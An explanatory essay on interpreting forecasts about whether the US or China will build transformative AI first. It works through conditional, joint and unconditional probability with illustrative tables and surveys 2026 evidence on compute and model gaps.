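# Stating conditional and unconditional forecasts about the race to transformative AI

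## One forecast with several meanings, and the probability terms needed to read it

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts about the race to build it cover both when it will arrive and which country or company will build it first. The two are connected, since a country that leads today may not lead in fifteen years. Forecasters often put both into one sentence with a single percentage, so readers have to work out what the percentage measures.

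*Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* (Hazell, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a blog article of more than 6,000 words in seven bullet points, each with a confidence level. In one, Hazell wrote that it "seems likely" that the US is "much more likely to create transformative AI before China", then added "especially under short(ish) timelines (next 5-15 years)" and ended with 70%.

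The plainest reading is that the US has a 70% chance of developing transformative AI first, whenever it arrives. But "much more likely" already expresses a probability, so the 70% may be Hazell's confidence in that judgement. Being 70% sure that the US is a nine-to-one favourite is different from giving it a 70% chance of winning. The end of the sentence allows a third reading, that the US has a 70% chance of winning if transformative AI comes within about fifteen years, in which case the bullet gives no figure for later dates. Or the 70% may be Hazell's confidence both that the US is much more likely to win overall and that its advantage is larger if the technology comes soon. On that reading, Hazell would be wrong if either claim were false.

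The US could be "much more likely" than China to win the race and still have only an even chance of winning. For example, the US might have a 50% chance of being first and China 10%, with the remaining 40% covering other countries and the possibility that nobody succeeds.

Two days after the post went up, a commenter posting as MichaelA could not tell whether the 70% depended on short timelines or applied to the two claims jointly. MichaelA thought separate odds for each claim would be more useful in the second case, and proposed a rewording with two numbers: x% that the US reaches transformative AI before China, and y% that it does so if transformative AI arrives in the next 5 to 15 years. Hazell called this a "fair point" but gave neither number, explaining that the 70% came from writing the article, then the bullets, and then rereading each bullet to see how confident Hazell felt about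 it. This account best fits reading the 70% as confidence in the whole sentence, including its vague words.

In the same thread, Robi Rahman pointed out that a different bullet, marked 65%, held three claims: that China could still be important in second or third place, that second place might mean a lag of only a year or two, and that the gap would probably grow as the technology matured. Hazell said the 65% had been a guess at the chance that all three were true, and split it into 90%, 90% and 80%. Multiplied, these come to 64.8%. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all three hold could be anything from 60% to 80%. The original figure was therefore reasonable for the three claims together, but anyone who had taken it as Hazell's confidence in one of them would have been 15 to 25 points too low.

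### Transformative AI, timelines and leaders

The terms in Hazell's forecast also need definitions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a lot of room for judgement and added a more detailed definition. Under that definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Finally, a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would qualify if it drove the transition itself.

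The definition is looser than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. A system that far outperformed people in a few important sciences but was poor at everything else might count as transformative without being AGI. The definition still requires an enormous change. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. A reader who has the smaller change in mind will expect it sooner and may also expect a different winner.

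A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord gives one in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median is 2038, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 3 to 100 years away. "Short timelines" means that the stated level arrives within some number of years, and the phrase is of little use without the number. Hazell's number was fifteen years from early 2023, which ends in early 2038, so a forecaster with a timeline like Ord's gives roughly even odds to what Hazell called "short(ish)".

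In a forecast of this kind, the leader is the country or developer that first reaches the stated level. Who is ahead today is only evidence about who that will be. In September 2026, *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted an expert who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both describe the race in 2026, which may be long before anyone reaches the stated level.

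Forecasting sites usually ask about the date and the leader separately. As of July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In August 2025, 61 forecasters on a separate Metaculus page, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. All three companies are based in the US, so these forecasts imply at least a 74% chance that the first developer is American, whenever that happens. Even together, the two sets of forecasts don't show who is likely to lead if AGI comes in 2028, or how much that changes if it comes in 2036. To show that, forecasters would have to estimate each developer's chances separately for each possible arrival date.

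### Unconditional, conditional and joint probability

Philosophers disagree about what probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists a person's degree of confidence among the main concepts. Probability has that meaning here because nobody can rerun the race to transformative AI many times and count American wins.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 mornings, and a commuter's train is late on 12 of the rainy mornings and 7 of the 70 dry ones.

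The *unconditional probability* of a late train is the probability that it is late whatever the weather. The train is late on 12 + 7 = 19 mornings out of 100, or 19%. The *joint probability* of rain and a late train is the probability that both happen. They do on 12 mornings out of 100, or 12%. The *conditional probability* of a late train given rain is the probability that the train is late, supposing that it rains. Only the 30 wet mornings count, and the train is late on 12 of them, or 40%.

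With A for the late train and B for rain, the usual notation for that last quantity is P(A|B), which people read aloud as "the probability of A given B". The rule that connects it to the other two kinds is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is greater than zero.

In the example, 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40.

The *law of total probability* runs in the other direction, from conditional probabilities to an unconditional one. A late train comes either with rain or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). The rule above turns each joint probability into a product, as the textbook chapter *Law of Total Probability* sets out:

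P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B)

For the train this is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.19. The law works for any number of cases, as long as they cover every possibility and do not overlap. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an event's probability as the average of its probabilities under the different scenarios, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

Suppose a neighbour says the train may well be late, especially if it rains, and adds "40%". A commuter who sees a clear sky wants the probability of a delay in dry weather, which is 10%, but can't work it out from the remark. Readers of Hazell's bullet have much the same problem.

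### From the train to the race

For the race, A is "the US builds transformative AI first" and the scenarios are arrival windows, which are non-overlapping periods in a forecaster's timeline. The windows used here come from the Forethought essay, in which Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline by US presidential term. Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, was forecasting the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table below combines the probability of arrival in each term with invented chances of an American win. These chances fall as the date gets later, as they would for a forecaster who expected China to catch up in chips.

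| Arrival window | Probability of arrival then (Kokotajlo) | Chance that the US is first, given arrival then (invented) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 90% | 25.2% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 80% | 28.0% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 55% | 7.2% |
| Later | 24% | 40% | 9.6% |
| All windows | 100% | | 70.0% |

The unconditional probability of an American win is 70%. Here "short timelines" means arrival before January 2037. The probability that the US wins is 79% given short timelines and 40% given a later arrival. The joint probability that transformative AI arrives before 2037 and the US builds it is 60%. All four numbers describe one person's consistent opinion, and that person could attach any of them to a sentence like Hazell's without lying.

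A second forecaster might accept every figure in the third column but assign 10%, 15%, 15% and 60% to the four windows, which gives an unconditional probability of 53%. The two forecasters agree completely about China and differ only over how soon the technology will come, but 70% and 53% can look like a dispute about China's prospects.

The windows should also include "never". If nobody ever builds transformative AI, the US can't build it first, so any probability in that window adds nothing to the American total. Moving ten points from "later" to "never" in the table would lower that total from 70% to 66%. A forecaster who leaves out "never" is giving the chance that the US builds it first *if anyone builds it*.

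The same arithmetic applies if Hazell's 70% was confidence in the words "much more likely". Suppose those words mean a 90% chance of a US win, and that Hazell would call the race even if they were wrong. The chance of a US win is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. If Hazell would instead think China would probably win in that case, and give the US a 20% chance, the result is 69%. Nothing in the bullet indicates which alternative Hazell had in mind.

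This distinction matters most to a reader who disagrees with the forecaster about dates. A reader who rules out arrival before 2037 can treat the unconditional 70% as the forecaster's overall view, knowing that most of it comes from windows the reader rejects. The reader can also use the 40% estimate, which is conditional on later arrival, and ignore the forecaster's timeline. But the reader cannot use a number that mixes an overall estimate with an estimate for short timelines, because the two can't be separated.

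Giving values for MichaelA's x and y would have resolved most of the ambiguity. Because the overall figure is an average, "especially" also implies something Hazell left unstated, which is that the US must do worse than average if the technology doesn't come soon. How much worse depends on the probability of short timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives the US a 70% chance overall (x) and a 79% chance if timelines are short (y). If the forecaster also puts the probability of short timelines at 76%, the US's chance in the remaining cases must be about 40%. If the probability of short timelines is only 50%, that chance rises to 61%.

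## How the likely leader depends on when transformative AI arrives

The main reason to think the US has a better chance in an early race than a late one is its lead in computing power, or compute. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. American companies have far more of them than Chinese companies, and China would need years to build an industry that could make up the difference.

### The case for an early American win

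The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) makes this argument in defence of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI systems dramatically speed up AI research in 2027 and 2028, which the group calls an intelligence explosion. China tries to catch up by stealing American algorithms and finished models, but stays three to six months behind through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China.

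The group begins its reply by noting that the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the US and its allies. Since 2022 the US has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China, although Chinese companies have obtained many through loopholes and smuggling. The group estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI development, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production.

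The group gives the US only a few months' lead, despite its having five times as many chips as China, because it thinks what matters is how much compute a single project has, and both countries spread theirs over many companies. Google, which probably had the most compute, had only about 15% of the world total, and China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project, which then has 10% of world compute, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, at most twice as much. The group considers these assumptions conservative, because they have China pooling its chips quickly and the US hardly pooling at all.

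China might also make up for fewer chips with better algorithms. It has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this would be enough, partly because algorithmic ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, and partly because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, using AIs to increase the number of top-class researchers a thousandfold speeds up progress only 25-fold, so having two to four times as many talented people would make very little difference. The 25-fold figure comes from the group's modelling, not from observation. The argument about leaks doesn't depend on the model, and leaks also help explain why the group expects China to stay so close behind.

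All this applies to 2027 and 2028. To catch up with TSMC, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to either do without machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built, or reproduce them. If the US keeps enforcing its export controls as poorly as it did in 2025, the group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. The group concedes that if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position", and that its advantage in energy would also matter more at a later date.

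"A strong position" is as vague as Hazell's "much more likely". A forecaster could use the phrase while giving the US either a 60% or a 35% chance in the 2030s. The concession therefore shows which way the probability moves with the date, but not how far.

The likely leader also depends on policy. The group thinks enforcement could decide whether the US has a slight lead in 2027 that falls to nearly nothing by 2030, or a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. So even a probability for one arrival date averages over different policy outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives the US an 80% chance of leading in 2033 after strict enforcement and 50% after weak enforcement, and thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster's overall figure for 2033 is 65%, which matches neither case. Policy could also matter sooner. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China could overtake the US.

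### What could change by 2035

Ord's essay on broad timelines, the source of the presidential-term windows, also considers how a delay could change the companies and geopolitics involved. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same major companies and main technologies, and probably the same US president. By 2035, the leading AI companies could be different, perhaps because a financial bubble had burst and eliminated the firms that overextended themselves to be first. China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

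Ord also thinks that by 2035 the export controls "may well have backfired". They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by then China would have had 13 years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

The AI Futures Project and Ord agree that a late race is better for China than an early one, but they disagree about how strict controls would affect a late race. The AI Futures Project expects controls to delay Chinese self-sufficiency, perhaps until 2040, while Ord worries that they would bring it about. Both effects could be real. The net effect depends on whether China loses more from lacking foreign equipment than it gains from a protected market and a strong motive to replace that equipment. Neither offers a measurement that would settle this, but a forecaster who gives a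 figure for the 2030s has to take a position on it.

Ord divides the changes that come with a delay into systematic, partly predictable ones, such as the growth of a Chinese chip industry, and random ones. The random changes alone make today's leader a weaker favourite, even if they are as likely to help the US as China.

A simple calculation shows how. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Suppose that the lead is seven months today, and that each year changes it by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of five months. Suppose also that whichever country is ahead when transformative AI arrives is the first to build it. If the yearly changes are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that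 the US is still ahead after *t* years is

P(US ahead) = Φ(7 / (5√t)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives 92% after one year, 76% after four and 68% after nine, which is 2035. The five months is an invented figure, and real changes in the lead may not be independent of each other. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact number. The favourite's chance falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and in a contest between two countries it never drops below 50%.

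A forecaster needs a reason beyond uncertainty to put the US below 50%, such as a trend in China's favour or a real chance that a third country wins. The earlier table gave the US 40% in the last window, which makes sense for someone who expects China to catch up in chips, but not for someone who only thinks that 2040 is a long way off.

### How far behind China is in 2026

A forecaster might accept everything above and still reject the 90% chance of an early American win, arguing that the US has already lost its lead. The main source for this view is Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the Index's finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Caixin Global (2026) reports that the Index found a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' top models.

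Other measures also showed the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowing during the year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

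Estimates of the American lead in months look quite different. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution, that American laboratories led by six to nine months. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

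The choice of tests explains much of that difference. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both score close to full marks, so including many such tests in an average makes the gap look small. Developers can also prepare for public tests more easily than for private ones. CAISI is part of the government of one of the competing countries, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is harder to dismiss than a company's own.

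Kimi K3's results were similarly split. In one test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far AI models could get in developing attacks on 41 software flaws. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Rankings also change with every release. Chan and Castillo reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. In late October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an Artificial Analysis measure, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of three other American flagship models, which scored 53, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A forecaster who looked only at the latest ranking would have changed their mind about China twice in about three months.

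A small gap does not necessarily give China a nearly even chance of being first, because that chance also depends on how China keeps up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the US, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). A company that relies on distillation can follow closely, but it needs a more capable model to copy. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, a lag of a few months is weaker evidence that China could win than it looks. The post was about whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down, in which case the homegrown part would matter most.

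Reports from late November give some evidence that the American part is substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that the Chinese company Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad, which a US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to restrict. But Z.AI had also just released a smaller model that it said matched models about three or four times its size. The restrictions may widen the gap again, but these reports are too recent to show it.

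The evidence supports an American lead of several months in late 2026, though estimates of its size vary more than a single percentage conveys. A lead of that size is consistent with the US being a strong favourite if transformative AI arrives within a year or two. It gives much less support to a high probability that the US will lead if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, because a lead of several months could disappear long before then.

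### How the chip advantage could change by 2030

Compute may be a better guide to later windows than test scores, since a country can't build chip factories and data centres quickly. Recent estimates put the US further ahead than the 2024 ratio of five to one. Wang put American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. In October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the advantage at about nine to one and called it a "multiyear lead", in contrast to a lead of a few months in research and development.

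These ratios don't all measure the same thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But Chinese and American companies can both rent chips in Malaysia, so a count by location can differ from a count by who has access.

The most useful estimates for a forecast conditional on dates come from the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026). *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two US policies. In one, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In the other, the US enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip exports. For each policy, Rhodium considers both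 a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | Weak expansion | 7 times | 5 times |
| Deals with China | Strong expansion | 7 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | Weak expansion | 12 times | 17 times |
| Strict controls | Strong expansion | 12 times | 5 times |

The argument for "especially if it comes soon" depends on the American advantage shrinking over time. Between 2027 and 2030 it shrinks in three of the four cases and grows in the other. A forecaster who expects strict controls and a struggling Chinese chip industry could reasonably give the US a better chance in 2030 than in 2027. Whether an earlier arrival favors the US therefore depends on what one forecasts about policy and manufacturing. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between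 the two policies.

The AI Futures Project's point about pooling also applies to a threefold American lead in compute. In its scenario, the leading American company has between a fifth and just over a quarter of American compute, and the Chinese national project has two-thirds of China's. With those shares, a national advantage of three to one would give the two projects about the same amount of compute, and an advantage of 17 to one would give the American project at least five times as much as the Chinese one. The effect on research is less clear. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable rival does research only about 1.9 times as fast.

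People also disagree about whether an early lead would last. Some expect the leading country to gain a permanent advantage once AI systems can build their successors without human help. Rhodium places Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls in this camp, and they believe the US has limited time to use its advantage in compute. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, treats self-improving AI as one more step in normal development and argues that tighter controls would speed up China's move toward self-reliance. If the first group is right, whoever leads when self-improvement takes off will probably also reach any higher threshold first. If Huang is right, another country could still overtake that leader and be the first to meet a more demanding definition of transformative AI several years later.

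Rhodium's figures stop in 2030. For the later windows, a forecaster has little to rely on besides arguments like those of Ord and the AI Futures Project, and should be less confident in forecasts for those years.

### The race table with a gentler decline

The chances below are invented, like those in the earlier table, but they fall from 90% to 50% rather than to 40%. They would suit a forecaster who thinks the US is well ahead now and expects its advantage to erode over time without China becoming the favourite. The evidence above could support quite different numbers.

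As in the earlier example, the first forecaster has Kokotajlo's timeline and the second has a much later one. They again agree about America's chances in every window.

| Arrival window | Chance that the US is first, given arrival then (invented) | First forecaster: arrival | Product | Second forecaster: arrival (invented) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 90% | 28% | 25.2% | 10% | 9.0% |
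| January 2029 to January 2033 | 75% | 35% | 26.3% | 15% | 11.3% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 60% | 13% | 7.8% | 15% | 9.0% |
| Later | 50% | 24% | 12.0% | 60% | 30.0% |
| All windows | | 100% | 71.3% | 100% | 59.3% |

The totals are 71% and 59%. With the steeper decline in the earlier table, the same two timelines gave 70% and 53%. The second forecaster's total changes by six points and the first's by only one, because the first puts little weight on the late windows where the two sets of chances differ most. If the US had the same chance in every window, the two forecasters would agree on the total however much they disagreed about dates.

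Forecasters can also agree on the overall probability while disagreeing about particular windows. A third forecaster who gives the US a 71% chance in every window reaches the same overall figure as the first. But if the race ends after January 2037, the first gives the US a 50% chance and the third gives it 71%.

The same table also gives probabilities for several other questions, and they are far from 71%. The joint probability that transformative AI arrives before January 2029 and the US builds it first is 25%. The first forecaster thinks the US would very probably win a race that ended by then, though a careless reader could take "a 25% chance that the US builds transformative AI by January 2029" as pessimism about the US. Of the remaining 75%, 72 points are the chance that the technology arrives later, and only about 3 are the chance that another country builds it before then.

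The condition can also run the other way. Supposing that the US was first, the probability that it got there before January 2029 is the joint probability divided by the total:

P(before 2029 | US first) = 0.252 / 0.7125 = 35%.

The table gives a 90% chance that the US is first if transformative AI arrives before 2029. The reverse probability, that transformative AI arrived before 2029 if the US was first, is 35%. People often confuse the two, and here that would be an error of 55 percentage points. The 35% is a little higher than the unconditional 28% because an American win is weak evidence of an early arrival. If another country won, the chance that transformative AI had arrived before 2029 would be only about 10%.

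Adding "never" as a possible outcome makes the overall chance that the US builds transformative AI first differ from the chance that the US is first given that somebody builds it. Suppose the first forecaster moves 6 of the 24 points in the last window to "never". The overall chance falls by 3 points, to 68%, but the conditional chance rises to 73% (68.25 divided by 94), because the 6 points came out of the window in which the US was least likely to be first. A reader who sees one forecaster's estimate go from 71% to 68% and another's from 71% to 73% could easily conclude that they had reacted to news about China in opposite ways, when both had made the same change to their timelines.

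Kokotajlo's views have changed since Ord read off those probabilities. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The post defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The new forecast can't be added directly to the table, because AI that can replace AI researchers may arrive before AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. But it suggests that the 28% for the current presidential term no longer reflects Kokotajlo's view.

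Suppose the first forecaster responds by changing the four probabilities of arrival to 60%, 20%, 8% and 12%. If the US's chance of leading in each window stays the same, its overall chance rises from 71% to 80%, only because the arrival probabilities have changed. Now suppose the forecaster is also impressed by Kimi K3.1 Pro and cuts the US's chance in the first window from 90% to 75%. The overall chance returns to 71%. Someone following only that number would miss that the forecaster has changed their mind about both the date and the state of the race, and no longer thinks the US would do better before 2029 than in the four years after it.

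## What the condition says and how a conditional forecast is checked

People might use the forecast "if the US tightens its export controls, it will probably build transformative AI first" in different ways. Someone who has just read that the US tightened the controls might use it to decide what to expect, while an official who has yet to make the decision might use it to judge what difference tighter controls would make. Both want the probability that the US builds transformative AI first given tighter controls, but the right number for one can be badly wrong for the other.

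The reasons a government acts may also affect who wins the race. Suppose the US government is more likely to tighten controls when China is close behind. News of tighter controls would then also be evidence that the race is close. The example below uses invented numbers for a forecaster who thinks China is equally likely to be close or far behind.

| | China close behind (50%) | China far behind (50%) |
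|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US tightens controls | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the US is first with tighter controls | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the US is first without them | 50% | 80% |

Tighter controls add ten percentage points to the US's chance of being first, whether China is close behind or far behind. But China is close behind in 80% of the cases in which Washington tightens controls, so the US is first in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% of them. When Washington does nothing, China is usually far behind, and the US is first in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74% of cases. This forecaster should therefore lower their estimate of the US's chance if they learn that Washington has tightened controls, even though the controls help the US.

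The official's decision doesn't change how close China is, so for the official the two columns still have equal weights. The US's chance is then 75% with tighter controls and 65% without them.

The newspaper reader's number is the ordinary conditional probability, P(A|B), which is the probability of A on learning that B holds. The official's number, which statisticians write as P(A|do(B)), is the probability of A if someone brings B about from outside without changing what would normally lead to B. The condition is evidential in the first case and causal in the second. The two numbers differ here because Washington's policy and the result of the race have a common cause, the size of China's lag.

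Short timelines are mostly an evidential condition, since nobody simply picks the date on which transformative AI arrives. Arrival by 2029 would be evidence that existing methods and more chips were enough, which favours the country with the most chips. If it takes until 2045, progress probably needed ideas that nobody had in 2026, and a lead in chips may have counted for less. A forecaster could therefore give the US much better odds if transformative AI arrives early, and still think the date itself has no effect on who wins. Those odds would then be no reason for the US to hurry, because hurrying can't remove the need for new ideas.

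The AI Futures Project makes a different argument, that a delay gives China time to build chip factories, so bringing the date forward would itself help the US. Either argument can support the phrase "especially if it comes soon", but only the one about factories supports a policy of speeding up.

### Scenarios that depend on policy

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, which describes two scenarios that depend on what American policymakers do. In the first, they close the loopholes in chip controls, disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and speed up AI adoption in democracies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, policymakers leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

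The condition is clearly causal, since Anthropic is urging policymakers to bring about the first scenario. Anthropic calls both scenarios hypothetical and gives no probability for either. It also doesn't estimate how likely the policies it recommends are to produce the lead it describes, writing only that locking in such a lead "may be possible". Because Anthropic presents the policies as a package, a reader can't tell what it would expect if the US government stopped chip smuggling but not distillation.

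Anthropic mentions the arrival date only in passing, introducing 2028 as the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", and gives no probability or later alternative. Both scenarios depend on arrival by then. A reader who accepts the timeline in the race tables, which give a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, should think it more likely than not that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2028. Neither scenario covers who would lead if it arrived in 2033.

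The scenarios also differ less about who leads than they seem to. Anthropic's introduction to the second one describes Chinese firms catching up with America and even overtaking it. In the full scenario, they come close to parity without reaching it, and democracies enjoy no security advantage "despite having developed the technology first". If the leader is whoever develops the technology first, the US leads in both scenarios. They therefore don't support the forecast that China will be first if the US fails to act, though a reader of the introduction could easily think they do. The scenarios differ in the size of the US lead and how much good it does. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest in which adoption at home and sales abroad matter as well as having the best model.

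A simulation that a forum user built to settle arguments about racing China has a different problem with its condition. It scores outcomes on a scale where human extinction is worth 0 and success by a single international project is worth 1. Racing scores slightly higher than not racing, at 0.754 to 0.722. A commenter pointed out that the 0.722 covers only outcomes in which China builds transformative AI first, which assumes that China is certain to win if the US doesn't race. The commenter thought there was a good chance that China would slow down if the US did. The simulation's author agreed and added that the US might also go more slowly and still have a better than even chance of being first.

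In fairness, the model's author set out to estimate what the US would lose by giving up the race entirely, which almost by definition means a Chinese win. But "not racing" covers much more than that, enough to change the result. An American win in a race is worth about 0.855 in the model. If an American win without a race were worth the same, the US would need only about a one-in-four chance of being first anyway for the two policies to have equal value.

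The simulation also doesn't account for factors that would make transformative AI easier or harder to build in both the US and China. Its author put China about a year behind but drew the two arrival dates independently, from distributions that span decades, so the US wins only about 53% of the simulated races. In reality, a country that stayed a year behind would rarely win. The author also saw this problem but hadn't found an easy way to fix it.

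### Forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

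| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The Institute describes the difference as a fivefold increase in risk and writes that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The forecasters suggested that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. If this effect accounted for the whole difference, a policy that turned rapid progress into slow progress would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%.

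Speed probably doesn't account for all of the difference in risk between the scenarios. They also differ in what AI can do by 2030, and a system that surpasses the best humans could be dangerous however long it took to build. Rapid progress might also be a sign that powerful AI is easy to build, so that many groups could build it, or that governments had failed to restrain the companies. Both would raise the risk, and neither would disappear if one country slowed its own companies. Progress that is slow because the technical problems are hard may also be safer than progress slowed by a treaty that could collapse. The risk after a deliberate slowdown could therefore be well above 2%.

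The panel's median expert also expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, so the forecasters presumably reasoned that rapid progress through 2030 would mean AI was already advancing quickly in 2026, and that this would lead to more fraud. For 2031 they expected $46 billion and $70 billion, and some of that gap may have the same explanation.

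In the next wave, in June and July, experts forecast AI's benefits under the same scenarios. According to one heading in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress "would increase" American life expectancy by almost 16 years by 2100. The experts' median forecasts were 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. These are forecasts for two kinds of world, and the experts didn't estimate how life expectancy would change if someone moved the US from one to the other, though a causal reading is more natural here because AI could plainly speed up medical research.

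The overall risk of catastrophe cannot be calculated from 2% and 10% alone. It also depends on how likely each scenario is and on the risk in the many scenarios between them, for which the Institute gives no figure. If that risk is also between 2% and 10%, the overall risk could be anywhere in that range.

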